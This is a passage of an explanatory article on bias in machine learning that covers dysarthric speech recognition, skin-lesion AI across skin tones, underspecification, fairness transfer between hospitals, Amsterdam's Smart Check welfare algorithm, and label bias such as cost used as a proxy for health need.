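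People with impaired speech are harder to treat as one group. In dysarthria, weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech slurred. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports word error rates of 1.6% for Whisper and 1.7% for the commercial service AssemblyAI on mild dysarthria, but errors rose with severity in every system. The test left out single-word commands, so it may not show how well these speakers could operate a voice-controlled device. Severe slurring can also remove differences between sounds that any listener needs to tell words apart. More recordings would not restore those differences, although recordings of the same person might help a recogniser learn that person's speech habits.

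### Targeted speech data

Collecting data from the affected group has helped. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), researchers used a program that recognises dialects to pick out suitable audio, then fine-tuned a speech recogniser on it (continued its training with the new examples). In relative terms, the word error rate for African American English fell by 7.7%, and the gap with mainstream American English fell by 38.9%. If the error rate for mainstream speech stayed at 16%, for example, these figures would fit a fall from 20% to about 18.5% for African American English. A modest improvement for the group can remove a large part of a small gap, but it would have closed a smaller share of gaps as wide as those of 2020.

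Balancing training data across groups has not always made a system equally accurate for them. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which researchers balanced the training data across dialects and the recogniser still did better on some than on others. They also cite researchers working on Dutch and Mandarin who attribute only a fraction of the gaps between groups to differences in pronunciation.

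### Skin disease

Programs that diagnose skin disease learn from photographs, but the main public archives contain too few images of dark skin, according to *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a 2026 review. To test the effect of this shortage, Daneshjou and colleagues assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images set, which covers a range of skin tones and has diagnoses that a laboratory confirmed from tissue. The programs they tested did worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, another 2026 review, reports that fine-tuning on suitable images reduced the gap.

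*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 review that pooled results from many studies, found that the gap persists. The AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin, which means about seven fewer correct rankings in every hundred pairs of images. The review attributes this to the imbalance in training data, but the difference in scores alone can't show whether the cause is a shortage of images of darker skin or that those images are harder to read.

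A related task is outlining a mole or other lesion, which a program may do before trying to diagnose it. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) gives results from an earlier study that scored these outlines by their overlap with a reference outline, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.904 on light skin, 0.878 on medium skin and 0.744 on dark skin. If the two outlines have the same area, they share about 90% of it on light skin and 74% on dark skin. Some of the difference may be statistical noise, because a dark mole stands out less against dark skin. Better lighting or a different camera might then help more than more photographs of the same kind.

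Such figures are still uncommon. Of the 24 studies that Fahad and colleagues reviewed, only three dealt mainly with fairness. The Diverse Dermatology Images set is small. Researchers sort its images by the Fitzpatrick scale, but *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that this scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone. Two people with the same Fitzpatrick type may look quite different in a photograph.

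The set also lacks patients' ages and symptoms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* used 102 of its images to test phone apps and had to leave out Aysa, a popular one, because it asks for that information. A doctor would normally want to know how fast a mole has grown and whether skin cancer runs in the family. Working from the picture alone limits a program's accuracy for every skin tone, and balancing the archive would not raise that limit.

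Balancing training data by skin tone can leave other gaps. In an international skin-image competition in 2019, the best program's accuracy, averaged over the diagnoses, was 82.0% on familiar kinds of images and 58.8% on a set meant to resemble images from ordinary clinics. Diseases absent from the training data were especially difficult. A developer could collect images from equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients and still have no examples of those diseases.

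### When a group's own data makes no difference

Alloula and colleagues tested whether a model needs examples from a group to perform well for that group. They fine-tuned pretrained models on datasets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The tasks included detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, classifying skin lesions and spotting toxic comments.

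For some groups, their share of the fine-tuning data made no difference to accuracy. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none at all. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source. The total number of examples stayed fixed, so each example added from one group replaced one from the other. An unchanged result therefore means that the group's own examples helped no more than the other group's did, not that the data was useless.

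Groups that were rare in the original training data, or on which the model had done badly, did not consistently gain the most from a larger share of the data. Patients with support devices, for example, made up less than 20% of the original chest X-ray data, but increasing their share did not improve the model's results for them.

Alloula and colleagues propose that how much a group's share of the training data affects accuracy depends on how the model represents the groups internally. A model turns each image or text into a long list of numbers before giving its answer. If two groups have similar lists for cases with the same correct answer, what the model learns from one group carries over to the other, but if the lists are far apart, the model needs examples from both. For models in which only the final step changes during fine-tuning, they proved that similar representations limit how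 much changing the mix of groups can alter each group's accuracy. In their wider experiments, a group's share tended to have a larger effect when the representations were further apart, though they call the evidence that this separation causes the effect preliminary.

Developers can also rebalance a dataset by discarding examples from the larger group. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues show for a simple kind of classifier that this can help the group with the worst results. They explain that the larger group tends to contain a larger number of extreme cases, which can pull the line between "yes" and "no" to a place that works poorly for the smaller group.

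None of these methods corrects wrong labels. If a developer added thousands more images to the chest X-ray collection from the previous section and labeled them by the same process, the new pneumothorax labels would contain the same kinds of mistakes. Paying radiologists to relabel the existing images would be better.

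## Why test data from the same source repeat the gap

A held-out test usually can't show which groups the training data lacks, because its cases come from the same collection and lack the same groups.

### What shuffling preserves

The company in the first section shuffled 100,000 messages from a dozen clinics and set 10,000 aside for testing. Because every message was equally likely to be set aside, a group that makes up 5% of the collection makes up about 5% of both the training data and the test set, and a group missing from the collection is missing from both. Suppose none of the clinics lets patients dictate their messages. The program never learns from a dictated message, with its missing punctuation and misheard words, and the test never includes one. The formula for overall accuracy multiplies the program's accuracy on dictated messages by their share of the test set, which is zero,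 so the score is 95.2% whether the program would get all of them right or all of them wrong. Breaking the score down by group wouldn't show which, because the test set has no dictated messages to score.

Shuffling also preserves shortcuts. Suppose that two of the clinics use a web form that adds the line "sent outside office hours". Patients there rarely write in the evening unless something is wrong, and 80% of the messages with this line need a call the same day. A program that answers "call today" whenever it finds the line will be correct for about 80% of these messages in both training and testing, because both sets came through the same form. But in a town where many patients work all day and write in the evening about routine matters, perhaps only 10% of such messages need a call the same day, and the program would be wrong about the other 90%.

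*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a real case much like that of the chest drains. A program for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had made around lesions they judged cancerous. Held-out photographs from the same clinics would have the same marks, but a lesion that no doctor has examined yet would have none. Researchers use "distribution shift" for any such difference between the data developers use to build and test a system and the data it processes in use.

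### Programs that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

A program's starting parameters and the order of its training examples usually depend on a random seed, which is an arbitrary number. If the company trains its message sorter twice with different seeds, it gets two different programs. If both score 95.2%, the company has no reason to prefer either.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process "underspecified" when it can produce many programs that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. This differs from the ink-mark problem, where training favoured the shortcut because a program that ignored the marks would have scored worse on the held-out photographs. In an underspecified process, a program can score equally well with or without the shortcut, and the seed may determine whether it learns the shortcut.

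One of their experiments used BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters. They trained five copies from scratch with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, again changing only the seed. All 100 resulting models got between 96.0% and 96.5% of the standard test cases right.

The researchers then gave the programs sentences that mentioned a professional, such as a doctor, and one other person. The wording always made clear who the pronoun referred to, so its gender should have made no difference. For each profession, they measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the program's confidence that it referred to the professional, and compared these changes with the percentage of women in that profession in US labour statistics. A correlation of 0 would mean that the changes were unrelated to the real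 gender balance of jobs, and 1 would mean that they followed it exactly. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on this task, and from 0.3 to 0.7 on a second task, judging how similar two sentences are.

So a developer could have released a program that relied on gender about twice as much as another candidate with almost the same score. Picking the most accurate of the 100 would not have helped, because accuracy on the standard pronoun test was almost unrelated to reliance on gender (the rank correlation was 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.28).

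The same thing happened with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The versions' AUCs varied more on these images than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from the new camera could not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). The type of camera depends on the clinic a patient goes to, and developers intend such models partly for places that are short of doctors.

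Evidence about skin tone was weaker. Ten versions of a model for skin conditions varied in accuracy within each Fitzpatrick skin type. Chance could explain the variation for types II, III and V. It was a less likely explanation for type IV (p = 0.03), but one such result among four comparisons is not strong evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

They recommend testing directly for any behaviour that matters in use. If several candidates tie on the held-out test, a developer can choose the one that does best on these extra tests and lose little or no overall accuracy. But somebody has to think of each test and find the cases for it. The company with the message sorter would have to collect dictated messages before it could compare ten versions on them.

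### Accuracy on the line

Rankings of image classifiers often carry over to new data even when their accuracy figures do not. This makes same-source testing look safer, at least for choosing between models. In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported that plotting many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on new data usually produces points close to a rising straight line, a pattern called "accuracy on the line".

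Some researchers took the pattern as a sign that spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. A model that relied on them would gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on new data, so it would fall off the line. The pattern is clearest among models of very different quality. Among 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in their random seed, D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable link between accuracy on ordinary photographs and accuracy on badly pixelated or blurred ones.

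Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the line is often a product of averaging. An invented example shows how this could happen with two models that read X-rays:

| | Familiar hospitals | New hospital, 23% of X-rays | New hospital, other 77% | New hospital overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 95% | 70% | 76% |
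| Model B | 80% | 50% | 75% | 69% |

Model A is better at the familiar hospitals and better overall at the new one, as the line predicts. But it is worse on 77% of the new hospital's X-rays, which the overall result doesn't show because Model A has a large lead on the other 23%.

To look for such subsets in real data, Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning data from a different source than the training data.) For chest X-rays, it worked as follows:

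1. They trained 1,800 models to decide whether an X-ray showed any of a list of conditions. The training images came from four public collections, and held-out images from the same collections gave each model's accuracy on familiar data.
2. They ran the models on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection, which came from a hospital in Boston, and recorded whether each model was right about each image.
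3. They chose a size for the subset, gave each Boston X-ray a weight between 0 and 1, and had software adjust the weights step by step. The aim was to make the correlation between the models' familiar accuracy and their accuracy on the weighted X-rays as low as possible. A penalty kept the total of the weights near the chosen size, and the process pushed individual weights towards 0 (leave out) or 1 (include).
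4. They recalculated the correlation with models that they had kept out of the search.

Across all the X-rays from the new hospital in Boston, the correlation between models' accuracy on the familiar collections and their accuracy on the new images was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, or 77% of the total, it was −0.60, so models that did better on the familiar collections tended to do worse on these images. A correlation measures the direction and consistency of a relationship but not the size of the differences, so the better models may have been only a few percentage points less accurate on this subset.

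Because the software searched so many X-rays for a negative correlation, it might have found one just by picking images that some models happened to get wrong. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues kept some models out of the search. They also repeated the analysis with different families of model in the search and in the final check, which changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion. Subsets chosen at random kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, which suggests that the method was not just collecting hard or mislabelled cases. The method also did not find large subsets in every dataset. In a set of drawings and photographs of objects, the largest subset with a clear negative correlation was 6% of the new images.

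These checks make it unlikely that the result is an accident of particular models. However, the search and the final check used the same X-rays, so the study doesn't show that the pattern would hold for the hospital's next 50,000 images. It also provides little information about which patients are affected. Salaudeen and colleagues found that the subset differed from the full collection in sex, race and some conditions, particularly disorders of the lining of the lungs. But a subset containing most of the images can't differ much from the whole, and they did not identify the features that misled the models.

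### Fairness at one hospital and the next

A developer could test for gaps between groups as well as for accuracy, and correct them before release. But the correction may not last when the system moves to a new site. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in two medical applications (*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*). They argue that whether a correction works depends strongly on how the new data differs from the old, and that real differences can be more complicated than researchers often assume.

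Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, ran a much larger test. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and race and sex together). They trained some models in the ordinary way and others with methods designed to reduce gaps, such as giving more weight to neglected groups or penalising the model for storing information about race or sex. They then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections.

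Fairness was measured as the difference between two groups in how often a model missed disease. With ordinary training, some of these gaps were large even at the home hospital. For an enlarged heart, the gap was 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. The special methods could close this gap with little loss of overall performance.

Models that performed well overall in Boston also did well on the other collections, but their fairness was less predictable. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of task and patient grouping. In five, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the link was positive but weak. The correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere varied widely by task. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, and −0.50 for collapsed lungs, with patients grouped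 by race and sex.

They also compared one model's results on a Californian collection and the Boston one. The model identified X-rays with nothing wrong, so a false positive meant calling a sick patient healthy. In California, the false positive rates for women and men were practically equal. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 higher for men, so sick women were more likely than sick men to be called healthy. A fairness test in California would not have shown that the error rate would rise more for women.

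Choosing the model with the smallest gap on test data from the same source as its training data was therefore not the best way to get a small gap at new hospitals. Yang and colleagues got smaller gaps there by choosing models whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' age, race or sex. The gaps were still larger than they could have achieved by choosing models with data from the new hospitals.

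Researchers do not seem to have replicated this study directly, but a later one is relevant. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. It distinguished how well a model ranks images, which AUC measures, from the errors the model makes at its cut-off, the score above which it reports a finding. A model can have the same AUC for two groups but give one group higher scores overall. If both groups share a cut-off, that group gets more false alarms.

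None of the 117 models had an AUC that differed significantly between racial groups at either hospital. But at one hospital, 107 models had significant racial gaps in false positive rates, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays that did not show the finding. At the other, 54 did, with a median of 6. A developer who measured the gap at one hospital would have misjudged it at the other. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the cut-off for each group before retraining a model. They did not test whether a correction made at one hospital works at the next, so their results support Yang and colleagues only indirectly.

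External validation means testing a finished system on data from a place or period not used to build it. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review of ways to reduce bias in medical AI, ranks it above internal testing but notes that a system can pass a test on old records from another hospital and still behave differently in live use. Something similar happened in Amsterdam with a program for screening welfare applications.

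### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In June 2025, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published the history of this program, called Smart Check. Caseworkers in Amsterdam review each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted the program to take over the caseworkers' screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and to find real problems in a larger share of those investigations.

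Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud algorithm on 3,400 past investigations, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025, republished by the Pulitzer Center). The algorithm used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and deliberately left out gender, nationality and age. But the people the city had already investigated were not typical applicants. More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

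The city's main test of fairness was the share of each group that the program wrongly flagged, counting everyone in the group. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
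| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with no problem (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show the model treating non-Dutch applicants worse. The last row shows it treating Dutch applicants worse, because a flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch. Lighthouse Reports points out that when groups differ in how often their applications have real problems, narrowing the gap on one measure widens it on another. The city chose its measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

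Before the model went live, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. This test was more demanding than a random split of the training data, and it showed that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

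To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, making some cases count more than others. Suppose the data contained 100 Western applicants, 50 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. Counting each of the 50 as 1.1 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.92 gives each group 55 worth investigating. Adjusting the weights of the other applicants in the opposite direction gives each group 45 not worth investigating. In the reweighted data, nationality no longer predicts whether an applicant is worth investigating, so the model gains less from using facts correlated with nationality.

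The corrected model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. Internal tests also showed it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that needed a closer look. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, described the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that this gap was wider after the reweighting. A city spokesperson said its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

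The city also seems to have tested the correction on the same applications that revealed the bias. Once developers have used a set of cases to decide what to fix, a good result on those cases is weaker evidence of how the system will perform on new ones.

In the 2023 live pilot, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

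The program probably flagged too many applicants because, as Lighthouse Reports explains, problems were much more common in the training data than among real applicants, which made the cut-off score too low. Raising it could have fixed that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected for the new applicants, the mix of applicants may have changed, or chance may have contributed. If the applicants included 800 women and 800 men, and the program wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would not be statistically significant (z = 1.4). If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would be just significant (z = 2.1).

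The underlying figures also have flaws. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests that city staff ran on the data. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test cases, and some results for the corrected model differed slightly from those it had published.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality would not ensure fairness for narrower groups, such as migrant women. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, thought the problems might be fixable and wanted about another year of testing, but he acknowledged that the city could not say for certain that the program was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The city had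 spent an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city shelved the project altogether in autumn 2024.

Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. They too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's earlier analysis.

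## When the correct answers are wrong for one group

A test counts each recorded label as correct, so if staff at two hospitals make the same mistake when they record labels, testing one hospital's system on the other's data can't reveal it.

Suppose the nurses who labelled the message sorter's data misread some messages from second-language patients. Of the 200 test messages from these patients that needed a same-day call, the nurses marked 80 "can wait". A program that agreed with the nurses on every message would score 100%, overall and for every group, but would leave 40% of these urgent patients waiting. A better program that caught all 200 and otherwise agreed with the nurses would score 99.2%, because the test would count 80 of its correct answers as mistakes.

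Researchers call this problem label bias. It often comes from a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing of interest. For example, hospitals and insurers record how much each patient's care cost, but not how much care each patient needed.

### A perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

A hypothetical insurer has 400 places in a scheme that gives its sickest members extra nursing. Its members fall into two equally sick groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. People in group B live further from a clinic and get less treatment for the same illnesses, so they cost the insurer 25% less.

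| Chronic conditions | People in each group | Yearly cost, group A | Yearly cost, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| 5 | 100 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 4 | 100 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 3 or fewer | 700 | up to $6,000 | up to $4,500 |

The insurer builds a program that predicts each person's cost for the next year, and every prediction is correct to the dollar. The 400 people with the highest predicted costs get the places, 300 from group A and 100 from group B. If the insurer chose by number of conditions, the places would go to everyone with five or six, which is 200 people from each group. Instead, 100 people in group A with four conditions get places that would have gone to 100 people in group B with five.

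Breaking the results down by group would not reveal the problem, since the program has no errors in either group when judged by the cost records. But when it is measured against actual illness, its false negative rate is 0% for group A and 50% for group B. More data on group B wouldn't help, because the program already predicts that group's costs perfectly.

### An algorithm that predicted spending

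Many US health systems run schemes like this and use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

They obtained health records and algorithm scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and bills but not race, to predict the total cost of their care in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the scheme and asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

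The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs for each race would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured need separately by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at a given score, based on laboratory results and blood pressure readings. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate from earlier research that the difference in blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in the risk of death.

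The algorithm missed this because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower bills for surgery and specialists, and higher ones for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

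### Where the 46.5% comes from

The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of automatically selected patients who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The higher figure comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it. If the White patient had fewer chronic conditions, they gave the place to the Black patient, and they kept swapping until the next two patients in line were equally sick.

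Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute the 46.5% to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But Obermeyer and colleagues tested that idea in a separate experiment. They trained three new algorithms on two thirds of their data, each to predict a different quantity, and looked at the top 3% of scores among the remaining patients:

| Quantity predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
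|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients, but only to 26.7%. The simulation's figure is much higher, probably in part because of how it was designed. It used patients' actual illnesses, which would not be available to any algorithm a year ahead. It also moved only Black patients into the scheme, so White patients who were sick but below the cut-off stayed out.

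A developer whose benchmark was cost would have chosen the first algorithm, since its top 3% of patients accounted for the most spending.

Doctors made the final decision about who joined the scheme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.83). If the hospital had chosen the patients predicted to have the most health conditions at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

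### The developer's response

KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) names the developer as Optum, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company, it repeated their analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured people, and confirmed the result. Black patients in this data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

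The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the patients, inputs and training process the same. In this test on existing records, the excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. When the paper came out, they were still working without payment on an improved product.

New York State's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. They told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate by race, or to stop using it.

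### How wrong labels distort the measured gap

Wrong labels can exaggerate a gap between groups as well as hide one, as Optum's cost records did. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) studied programs that outline breast tumours on MRI scans in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*. The public collection they used has two outlines for each of its 1,506 patients, one by expert radiologists and one by an earlier program that did worse on younger women. They trained a new model on the experts' outlines, with equal numbers of patients from three age groups, and scored its overlap with each set of outlines from 0 to 1. The difference in scores between the youngest and oldest groups was 0.040 when measured against the experts' outlines and 0.056 against the earlier program's.

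The earlier program's outlines overstated the model's bias by 40%. But when the researchers trained a model on those outlines and scored it against the experts' outlines, the gap was 0.066. Developers increasingly use one model's output to label data for the next, and this result suggests that doing so can widen a gap between age groups even when they are equally represented.

In one experiment in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) deliberately shrank the outlines in some or all of the photographs of women and left those in photographs of men unchanged. This made the two groups easier to tell apart in the model's internal representations. They also point out that the usual overlap scores reduce all errors to one number, which hides where the errors are and whether a group's outlines are too large or too small.

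Developers also use labels after training to choose a model's cut-off. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) examines this step with a model that classifies breast density on mammograms. When one group's training labels were biased but the model couldn't distinguish the groups, a cut-off chosen with correct labels kept every group's results close to normal. A cut-off chosen with biased labels lowered the share of true cases the model found by nearly ten percentage points in all groups.

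When the model could tell the groups apart and the bias affected the largest one, the model found only 52% of that group's true cases if its cut-off was based on biased labels. Basing the cut-off on correct labels gave less protection to smaller groups that the model could recognise. If the bias was against one of these groups, the model found fewer of its true cases whether the cut-off was based on biased or correct labels.

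Label bias may do more damage than a shortage of data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in seven datasets by either removing a disadvantaged group's examples from the training data or changing some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, while leaving the test data unchanged. Wrong labels generally caused more unfairness than missing examples, especially when the model could infer group membership from other information in the data.

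However, the original labels were not necessarily right. One of the datasets records whether defendants reoffended, and Ceccon and colleagues note that policing patterns bias US crime data against Black people.

### Sleep apnoea

A measuring instrument can also bias the labels. People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing or breathe too shallowly during sleep. Under one common rule, a spell of shallow breathing counts only if blood oxygen falls by at least 4%. Sleep laboratories measure this with a pulse oximeter, which shines light through a finger or another part of the body. Pigment in darker skin can absorb some of the light and make the reading less accurate. The BMJ Group's *Home fingertip oxygen monitors less accurate for people with darker skin tones* (2026) describes the same problem in devices for home use.

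Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study by Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. They identified breathing events by airflow alone in sleep recordings from two long-running health studies. The share of these events that also met the 4% rule was 21% lower in Black participants than in white participants in one study, and 20% lower in the other.

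Suppose a white patient and a Black patient each have 30 airflow events an hour, and half of the white patient's events meet the rule. The white patient scores 15, the usual threshold for moderate apnoea. With 20% fewer events counted, the Black patient scores 12, which is mild.

Black participants' oxygen might really have fallen less often, so the researchers also scored severity by how the heart rate responded to each event. This method showed no comparable racial gap and was better at identifying Black participants who later had cardiovascular problems or died. The oxygen-based scores had no significant link with these outcomes. This is indirect evidence that the fault lies in the oxygen readings or the 4% rule. A program trained to apply the rule would learn the same undercount, and its answers would count as correct when tested against those of technicians who use the rule.

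In an earlier study, *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis*, Subramanian, Miner and colleagues (2025) compared the 4% rule with a looser one that accepts a 3% fall in oxygen or a brief arousal visible in the brain-wave recording. They expected the stricter rule to exclude more patients with darker skin, but in one urban hospital's records, switching between the rules affected diagnosis differently by sex but not by race. Both rules use the oximeter, though, so comparing them could miss an undercount that affects both.

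### When the neglected group gets the better score

Researchers usually expect a model to do worse for a group with little data and poorer care. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, investigated a case where the opposite seemed to happen. Their model predicts which patients will still be filling opioid prescriptions three to six months after surgery. Fewer than 5% of the patients in the data were Black, but the AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients (p = 0.004).

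AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, which is easier when their risks are far apart. Suppose a model knows every patient's true risk. In one group, half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 30% risk. In another, half have a 2% risk and half have a 38% risk. The average risk is 20% in both groups and the model's estimates are exactly right in both, but its AUC is 0.66 in the first group and 0.78 in the second.

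Black patients in the study had a wider spread of risk. To see how much this mattered, Ladhania and colleagues matched each Black patient in the test data with one or two White patients with similar characteristics. The AUC for the matched White patients was 0.88 with one match and 0.89 with two. The racial difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because matching discarded most of the White patients, which made any difference harder to detect. Matching closed roughly 30% to 45% of the gap in AUC.

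Ladhania and colleagues suggest that unequal care and living conditions may have produced the wider spread, so that disadvantage itself raised the score. They call their results consistent with this explanation but not proof of it, because they had no individual data on access to care or on the reliability of the labels. The label is a proxy based on the prescriptions patients filled, and earlier research found that Black patients have worse access to opioids.

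The model's AUC was higher for Black patients than for White patients, but so was its rate of false alarms. The outcome it was meant to predict occurred in 26% of Black patients and 20% of White patients.

### Choosing a better label

Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias because the hospital had a second measure of need. That measure also depends partly on care, since a doctor has to see a patient before recording a diagnosis. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than the measured gap. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they exist only for patients who had the tests.

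Without a second measure, developers can look for signs of label bias in the training data. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) propose training a model on part of the data, running it on the rest and flagging cases where it confidently disagrees with the labels. If these disagreements are much more common in one group, that group's labels may be worse. But the model may be wrong instead of the labels, and if it has learned the bias, it will agree with the biased labels. Their method for correcting label bias also needs a group whose labels are sound. It can choose this group automatically by finding the one the model learns most easily, but that group may simply have easier cases.

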